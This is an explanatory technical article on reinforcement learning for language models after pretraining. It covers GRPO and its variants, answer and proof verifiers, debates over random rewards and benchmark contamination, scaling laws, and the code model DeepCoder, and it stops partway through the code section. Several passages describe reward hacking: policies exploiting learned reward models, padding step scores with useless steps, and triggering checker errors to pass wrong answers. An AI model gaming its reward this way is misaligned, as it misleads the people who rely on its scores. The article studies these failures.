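# Reinforcement learning after pretraining in mathematics, code and agentic tasks

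## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities, and developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of documents, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the actual text more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows, in which the model learns to reproduce a far smaller set of example answers token by token. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model makes its own attempts at a task rather than reproducing supplied answers. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

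Developers first used reinforcement learning after pretraining to fit language models to human preferences. Annotators ranked answers, a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was trained to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that reasoning systems such as DeepSeek-R1 replaced the reward model with a check of whether the final answer matches the known one or the program passes its test cases. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the program or model that does the checking is called the verifier. Zhang (2026) writes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that researchers began applying the method to agentic tasks in 2024. In these tasks, the model acts over many turns, and in each one it does something, such as running a command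 or clicking a link, and its environment responds.

In an early run, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) took a model with 7 billion weights, pretrained heavily on code and mathematics, and fine-tuned it on 776,000 worked examples. It then applied reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 solutions to each. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%, and on the harder MATH set from 46.8% to 51.7%. The questions all came from the fine-tuning data, so the only new data in this last stage were the model's own attempts and their scores.

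### Copying examples and learning from attempts

Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing the next token or action, and they call one complete attempt sampled from it a rollout. The starting model is the model before a given reinforcement learning run. Papers often call it the "base model", even when it has already been fine-tuned.

SFT and reinforcement learning both adjust the log-probability of particular tokens, and *DeepSeekMath* compares methods by the coefficient on that adjustment. In SFT the coefficient is 1 for every token of every example. In reinforcement learning the tokens come from the policy's own rollouts and the coefficient depends on the score. It can therefore be negative, which lets training use bad examples by making their tokens less likely.

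Sampling fresh solutions from the current policy and making poor solutions less likely may both improve performance on the trained task. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-weight model, *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled once, before training, with fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled afresh from the current policy. The two methods performed similarly early on, but fresh sampling later did clearly better. Full reinforcement learning, which also makes poor solutions less likely, did better still. That further gain can't be credited to this difference alone, because full reinforcement learning also used graded scores from a learned reward model, while the other two methods used only right or wrong.

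Evidence suggests that how much a model forgets depends on whether it trains on its own samples or on outside text. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions under four objectives, which used either samples from the current policy or outside answers, each with and without negative examples. The versions that sampled from the current policy kept more of the model's older skills, and penalising wrong answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage over SFT in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. A plausible reason is that a policy's own samples are already fairly likely under that policy, so reweighting them changes it only a little, while outside answers can be very different from what it would produce. Whether this holds in the largest models remains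 open.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The current policy generates a group of rollouts for each prompt, the verifier scores every rollout, and the training software turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than a comparison value. An optimiser then updates the weights, and the updated policy generates the next set of rollouts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a generate-evaluate-update loop. Every update makes the existing rollouts out of date, so the policy has to keep generating new ones.

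The awkward part is the update. Ordinary neural network training needs a derivative of the score with respect to each weight, and "the tests passed" has no such derivative. The policy gradient gets round this. The quantity to maximise is the average reward, the sum over all possible rollouts τ of the probability of the rollout times its reward R(τ). Changing the weights θ leaves the reward of any particular rollout alone and changes only how probable that rollout is. Since the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, the gradient becomes an average that sampling can estimate:

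$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here π_θ is the policy, a_t is the token it sampled at position t, and s_t is everything before that token. Training samples rollouts and raises the log-probability of each one's tokens in proportion to its reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works through the steps. The derivation also covers tool use, because the environment's replies don't depend on the weights and so drop out of the gradient.

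Raw rewards make a noisy multiplier. Subtracting a comparison value reduces the noise, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged so long as the value doesn't depend on the token sampled (the probabilities of all the tokens sum to 1, so their derivatives cancel). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes its comparison value from the other rollouts of the same prompt. For rollout i in a group of G, with reward R_i, the advantage is

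$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. The mean includes the rollout's own reward, so the cancelling argument holds only approximately, which in practice seems to bother few people.

### The GRPO objective

The training software maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\frac{1}{G\,L_i}\,\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

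with the probability ratio

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

In the formula, q is the prompt, o_i is the i-th rollout, L_i is its length in tokens, and o_{i,t} is its t-th token, which follows the tokens o_{i,<t}. 𝔼 is an average over prompts and sampled groups. π_θ is the policy being trained, and π_θold is the copy that generated the rollouts. Dividing by L_i gives each rollout the same total weight whatever its length, so a token in a 2,000-token rollout counts a quarter as much as one in a 500-token rollout with the same advantage. Researchers training on mathematics later questioned this division by length.

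The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, and ε limits how much change the objective rewards. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If the rollout has a positive advantage, raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, after which the term is constant and its gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum, this limit applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors. If an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the gradient still moves it back.

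Clipping can affect the update only when the two policies differ. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so its ratios all equalled 1 and the formula reduced to the plain policy gradient with advantages in place of rewards. The ratio matters when the software makes several updates from one batch, or when an older copy of the policy generated the rollouts.

The last term is optional. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the starting model. The coefficient β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Shenfeld and colleagues left the penalty out and still saw little forgetting, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it mostly didn't matter, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

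GRPO is based on an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses the same ratio and clipping. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward from each partial rollout, and uses those predictions to give each token its own advantage. GRPO omits the critic, which is typically about as large as the policy, and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

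### A group of eight

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for one mathematics problem, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards are 0.75 above the mean and six are 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the two correct solutions somewhat more probable, including any clumsy or irrelevant ones, and every token in the six wrong solutions somewhat less probable.

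Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the single failure gets −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. Zhang instead defines the advantage as reward minus mean, which would give +0.875 and −0.125 in the first example.

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). The advantages are also 0 when all eight succeed. In both cases, the group has no effect on the weights apart from any KL penalty, although it took as much compute to generate as any other. All-failure groups are common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain no success. With groups of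 64, that falls to roughly 53%, but each group takes eight times as much compute to generate.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, show the effect in an artificial task, training models to produce one film quotation and rewarding only the whole phrase. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model that already produced the quotation in about 3.5% of samples did not improve for 40 steps, then learned it. A smaller Qwen model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The two models differ in size as well as starting probability, but models fine-tuned to almost never produce the quotation also failed. Training could reach behaviour that the starting model almost never produced when a graded reward gave partial credit for text closer to the target, so the obstacle is the combination of a rare behaviour and an all-or-nothing reward.

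### Outcome rewards and process rewards

The eight-rollout example uses an outcome reward, which is a single score given at the end of the whole rollout. A solution with nine correct lines and an error in the tenth therefore gets −0.58 on every line. Credit assignment is the problem of determining which parts of a rollout contributed to its result. One way to address it is to use a process reward, which scores individual steps.

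*DeepSeekMath* tried both an outcome version and a process version. In the process version, a second model scores each reasoning step, and the software normalises those scores across the whole group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones, so a token gets no credit for earlier steps. The process version beat the outcome version on the 1.3-billion-weight model.

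Reliable step scores are hard to get. One method that Zhang describes samples several continuations from a given step and labels the step by how many of them reach the right answer, which multiplies the amount of text to generate. Human labels can also be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong annotations in one carefully prepared dataset at about 20%. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, if step scores are simply added up, the policy can raise its total with safe but useless steps.

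### What changes between mathematics, code and agentic tasks

The training loop is much the same across domains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for agents too, where each member of the group is a whole multi-turn rollout. The rest of the setup differs by domain. The turn and token ranges below for mathematics and agentic tasks are typical figures from Zhang.

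| Task | Turns | What the verifier checks | When the reward usually arrives | What a rollout costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | Final answer against a known one | At the end | 200 to over 30,000 tokens |
| Competition programming | 1 | Program output on test cases | After the tests run | Generated tokens plus running the program |
| Household and shopping simulations | 5–20 | Whether the agent reached the goal | At the end of the episode | 5,000–30,000 tokens plus the simulator |
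| Software repositories | 20 to over 100 | Tests on the changed code | After the last edit | 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens plus a working copy of the project |

Sharing a single advantage across all the actions in a rollout is much cruder when the rollout is long. A wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of sensible actions after it, and it is often impossible to check each action separately. The value of a search query, for example, depends on what it returns, while a reader can verify a line of algebra immediately. Some methods try to address this problem by computing advantages for single steps.

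The other difference is the time spent generating rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which this took 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step. In their own smaller test, it took 49%, rising to 58% with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of generation takes 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model of 32 billion weights. In the simplest arrangement, the update can't begin until the slowest rollout finishes. Agentic tasks add more delay because the model must repeatedly process a growing history and then wait for tools to respond.

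Many systems therefore let generation and updating overlap. Some rollouts then come from a policy several updates old, and the probability ratio has to correct for the difference. Gholipour and colleagues note that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can also compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, which distorts the ratio even when the rollouts come from the current policy.

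### Pass@1 and pass@k

Evaluations of these models mostly report pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Generate n attempts per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and average over problems:

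$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. For the group of eight with two correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Treating 0.25 as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.75⁴ gives 0.68, but this method is biased and underestimates pass@4 on average.

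Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. One of the code models that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample and 77.5% within a hundred. They also found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, rises with k. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A comparison of pass@k before and after training therefore depends partly on the temperature chosen. The comparison matters because training might raise pass@1 simply by making the model produce answers more often that it already found occasionally before training.

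### The weights that training changes

The models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how these networks work internally, describes both parts as reading from a shared running representation, the residual stream, and adding their results back to it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

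Most of the weights are in the matrices inside these layers. Attention typically has four matrices (query, key, value and output) and the MLP has two or three. A reinforcement learning update normally adjusts all of them in every layer, but GRPO does not require this. An experimenter can train only one layer, or freeze all the original matrices and train small additions to them, as low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does. Because every layer writes to the same stream, changing one layer alters the input of every later layer, even if those later layers are frozen.

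## Mathematics: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and rewards for correct answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve competition mathematics by reinforcement learning without first copying worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described the training method, which Guo, Yang and colleagues published in Nature that September in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Many later training runs on mathematics use the same method or a modified version. A researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential".

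The starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek skipped SFT because it suspected that human solutions, which often leave out checking and backtracking, would narrow the range of approaches the model tried. A purely pretrained model only continues text, so it needs a prompt that makes an answer the likely continuation. DeepSeek's template included no advice on how to reason. It described a user who asks a question and an assistant who thinks first and then answers, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer.

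The reward was the sum of two scores with equal weight. The accuracy score for a mathematics question was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. The format score rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside the tags. The run also included logic questions and programming problems, which had their own automatic checks.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the system. Its later model, DeepSeek-R1, used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

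Each training step sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The KL coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty limited how fast the policy drifted more than how far it drifted overall. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) put the training time at 100,000 hours on H800 processors, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

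DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised the final figure to 86.7%.

The run left most of the stored weights unchanged, but the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to stop midway, write "wait" and go back over earlier steps. Part of the growth came from a change DeepSeek made at training step 8,200, although DeepSeek presents the growth as something the model developed by itself. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at that step.

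The self-correction was also present before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from the MATH set and found such passages in its responses. R1-Zero wrote more of them, but the responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek reports that its pretraining pages contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Researchers still dispute whether this kind of training adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

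R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore fine-tuned the starting model on thousands of readable examples first. That version scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, so the extra stages improved readability and general usefulness much more than mathematics.

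### How a program checks an answer

The checker first extracts the answer, usually from a box or a pair of tags that the prompt asked for. It then standardizes the notation and compares the result with the reference answer. If the strings differ, a symbolic algebra program can parse both as expressions and test whether their difference simplifies to zero, as it does for 1/√2 and √2/2. DeepSeek used one such program, SymPy, to compare answers when it filtered solutions for R1's fine-tuning data.

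Such a checker can reject correct work. The model may put the answer outside the box, write 50% where the reference has 0.5, or use notation that the parser can't read. Simplification sometimes fails to show that two equal expressions match, because no algorithm can decide equality for every pair of expressions. The checker can also accept bad work, because it compares only the final answer. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation, and so does an argument with two errors that cancel.

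Either mistake affects the whole group. In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts were correct. If the checker rejects one of those two, that solution's advantage changes from +1.73 to −0.38, and training makes a correct argument less likely. If the reasoning in all eight is wrong but one reaches the right number by luck, that one gets +2.65. Occasional errors may only slow training. An error that the policy can trigger reliably is worse, although the policy must first produce it by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

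Rewriting the questions can reduce false rejections. *DAPO* (2025), from a group led by the technology company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer is a whole number, which is easy to parse. Where the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question gives the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. However, some wrong answers now pass, since 12 − √6 also gives 19.

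### Dr. GRPO: removing two divisions

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by rollout length helps explain why answers grow longer. In the group of eight, a wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58. Spread over 500 tokens, that is about −0.0012 per token, and over 5,000 tokens it is a tenth of that. A longer wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

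Their repair, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), deletes both divisions and drops the KL penalty:

$$J_{\text{Dr}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde{A}_i\Big)\right],\qquad \tilde{A}_i=R_i-\mu$$

With this objective, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH questions for 27 hours on eight A100 processors. The trained model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.7% for the starting model with the same template. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary GRPO, but the model used fewer tokens because its wrong answers stopped getting longer.

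The objection to the standard deviation is less clear-cut. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as giving the most weight to prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the single odd rollout in a lopsided group, but not of the group's update as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the whole update for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G rollouts are correct, and length is left aside, it is

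$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-),\qquad g_{\text{Dr}}=\sigma^2\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradients of the log-probability for the correct and the wrong rollouts. Both methods give the most weight to groups with equal numbers of correct and wrong rollouts. In a group of eight, the multiplier under GRPO is 0.33 for one success and 0.5 for four. Under Dr. GRPO, the multipliers are 0.11 and 0.25. The group with one success therefore gets 66% of the weight of the evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

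Whether that extra weight is harmful depends on the goal of training. Dr. GRPO optimizes the average success rate, which is what most people would say they want. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, raises the share of the gradient coming from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. But in their small simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them, so someone who cares about the hardest problems might reasonably keep the division.

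### DAPO: clipping, sampling and length

The DAPO group started from a failure. DeepSeek had applied its R1-Zero recipe to Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47% on AIME 2024. The group ran ordinary GRPO on the same model and got 30%. Its repaired objective is

$$J_{\text{DAPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}L_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right],\qquad 0<k<G$$

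The asymmetric clipping addresses a loss of variety. In the group's first runs, the policy soon produced nearly identical answers to the same question, which left little to compare. The usual limit of 0.2 contributes to this. A token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, while a token with probability 0.01 has an upper limit of 0.012. DAPO keeps ε_low at 0.2 and raises ε_high to 0.28. Because the increases compound, ten rounds at the limit multiply a rare token's probability by about 12 instead of 6. DeepSeek had used a much higher ε of 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage.

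Dynamic sampling enforces the condition 0 < k < G by discarding groups in which every rollout is right or every one is wrong, and sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math would give no signal. Discarding them also skews the advantage estimates slightly. If a problem's true success rate is 1%, a mixed group of eight has a mean reward of at least 0.125, so a correct rollout looks less exceptional than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

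Dividing by the total number of tokens gives every token in the group equal weight, so long rollouts count for more than they do in GRPO. DAPO also changes what happens to rollouts that hit the length limit. Marking them all wrong would punish sound reasoning that merely ran out of room. The group first tried leaving them out of the update, then added a gradual penalty to the reward of +1 or −1 for the answer:

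$$R_{\text{length}}(L)=\begin{cases}0 & L\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<L\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & L>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. The group added the changes one at a time, each on top of those before it:

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Leave truncated rollouts out of the update | 36 |
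| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Add the gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Add dynamic sampling | 50 |

The final score beat DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps. Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain, but it was added last, and a different order might divide the credit differently. The gains of one or two points each amount to less than one extra problem solved out of 30.

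### Random rewards and leaked benchmarks

A higher score does not necessarily mean that the reward has taught the model something. The DAPO group noticed that reward on the training problems often correlated poorly with accuracy on held-out problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer contest.

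Training on random rewards should teach a model nothing, because the rewards are independent of the rollouts and so the updates that raise and lower a token's probability cancel on average. The experimenters suggested that clipping prevents this cancellation. Rare tokens can reach the upper limit that clipping sets on their probability, while common tokens never do, so random updates tend to reinforce what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing out program code, which may help it on these problems.

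*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that the main cause is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculation problems that no model could have seen, Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

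*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. Its experiments train on questions from sources that do not appear in Qwen's published list of training data. This is a fair defence of the training questions, but not of scores measured on MATH-500.

Some of the apparent learning in these runs may also be the model recovering from an unsuitable prompt. Liu and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's own template, 69.0% with no template and zero with DeepSeek's template. Removing Qwen's template alone thus added 18.4 points, close to the gain from training with random rewards.

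*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this more plausible. It describes training a partly pretrained OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens instead of problems, with coin-toss rewards. When the prompts kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was sharply different without the instruction. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen. Nothing in those prompts could have taught mathematics, so the training presumably strengthened a way of answering that the model already had.

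The dispute remains open, partly because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. It weakens the Dr. GRPO and DAPO results as evidence of new skill, since both come from Qwen2.5 models, which were released after AIME 2024. The comparisons between algorithms are less affected, because every version of DAPO started from the same model. R1-Zero's result is stronger evidence of new skill. Its starting model was also released after the contest, but DeepSeek screened the pretraining data for test problems, and the 62-point rise is far larger than any that random rewards have produced on AIME.

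### Rewards for proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness is hard to determine. A question that asks for a proof already states the conclusion, so even a bad attempt can end with the right line. Checking the final answer therefore isn't enough, and the reward has to depend on the steps.

DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, uses a trained verifier for this. The verifier reads the whole proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek trained it on proofs that experts had graded. A verifier trained only to match the experts' scores could give the right score while inventing faults, so a further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the listed faults exist. Training rewards the model that writes the proofs for scoring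 well with the verifier and for judging its own proofs accurately. With heavy computation at test time, the system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

This brings back the learned judge that DeepSeek had avoided in R1-Zero, along with the risk that the policy learns to get high scores for incorrect proofs. As the proof writer improves, its mistakes also become harder to spot. DeepSeek responded by running the verifier many times on difficult new proofs and using the combined verdicts to train a better verifier.

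A formal proof checker can grade proofs without a learned judge. In a language such as Lean, every step must follow by fixed rules, and a small program accepts or rejects the whole proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, with Lean's checks providing the reward, and together with a geometry system it reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. This method is still vulnerable to mistakes in translating problems into Lean. If a careless translation introduces contradictory assumptions, a valid formal proof can earn full reward without solving the original problem.

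### Scaling with compute and model size

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the error rate L on 500 held-out problems of the same kind. For a model with N weights and an amount X of compute or data, they found

$$\log L=-k(N)\log X+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

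E(N) sets the level of each model's curve, and k(N) is its learning efficiency. If k were 0.1, doubling the compute would cut the error rate by about 7%. k rises with model size towards a ceiling, K_max, and the gains from size shrink noticeably beyond 32 billion weights. For the same compute, the 32-billion-weight model at first outperformed the 72-billion-weight one because a smaller model completes more training steps.

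Tan and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion weights and found the same form of curve. This check matters because the trouble with random rewards is a reason to doubt a law fitted only to Qwen. The Llama curve had a lower peak, with about 50% accuracy for the largest model, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen. They also tested reusing a smaller set of problems. With the total amount of training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting.

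Their formula has no plateau above zero error, so it can't hold forever if some problems stay out of reach. Ghosh and colleagues build the plateau in. In the simplest version of their model, the average reward p moves from its starting value p₀ towards a limit p*:

$$p(t)=p^*-(p^*-p_0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

The rate λ sets how fast the gap closes. The full version adds a slow start, caused by the optimiser's momentum and the use of rollouts from older policies. It fitted the reward curves of three models well on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Both this curve and a power law can fit a limited stretch of training, so neither study is much help in predicting the effect of ten times the compute.

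Ghosh and colleagues' model also implies that sampling more rollouts per question reduces noise but does not change the average path of learning, and their runs at two group sizes roughly agreed with this. Bay and Yearick's calculation suggests that this does not hold for hard problems. When the language model solves a problem half the time, a group of eight rollouts gives 93% of the update that a very large group would give. When it solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight gives only 54%, and it takes 69 rollouts to reach 95% of the large-group update.

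## Competition programming: DeepCoder and rewards from unit tests

A competition programming problem requires a program that prints the right output for every valid input within a time limit. Thousands of different programs may be correct, so no answer key can list them all. Instead, the verifier runs the submitted program on unit tests, which are inputs with known outputs, and checks that its outputs match.

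DeepCoder-14B-Preview came from a well-documented run of this kind. Agentica, an open-source project at Berkeley, and the company Together AI released the model in April 2025 along with its data, code and training logs. The model card, Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, lists the starting model as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Before the run, this model could already reason at length, unlike R1-Zero's starting model, and solved about half of a set of recent contest problems.

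Finding usable problems was harder than in mathematics. In the post announcing the model, Luo, Tan and colleagues report trying five popular collections and finding some too easy and others full of flawed or missing tests. They settled on about 24,000 problems from TACO-Verified, SYNTHETIC-1 and the older part of the LiveCodeBench benchmark. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, they dropped duplicates, problems with fewer than five tests, problems that also appeared in the test set, and problems whose official solution failed any test. The last filter removes problems with wrong tests but not those with weak tests, because a correct program passes weak tests too.

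During training, each program ran on the problem's 15 hardest tests, judged by input length. The reward was 1 if the program passed all 15 within a limit of 6 to 12 seconds, and 0 if it failed any of them or the answer was badly formatted. A generated program might loop forever or delete files, so each one ran in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the rest of the system. Together AI's *Together Code Interpreter* (2025) describes batches of 1,024 problems, more than 100 sandboxes running at once, and a cost of 3 cents per problem.

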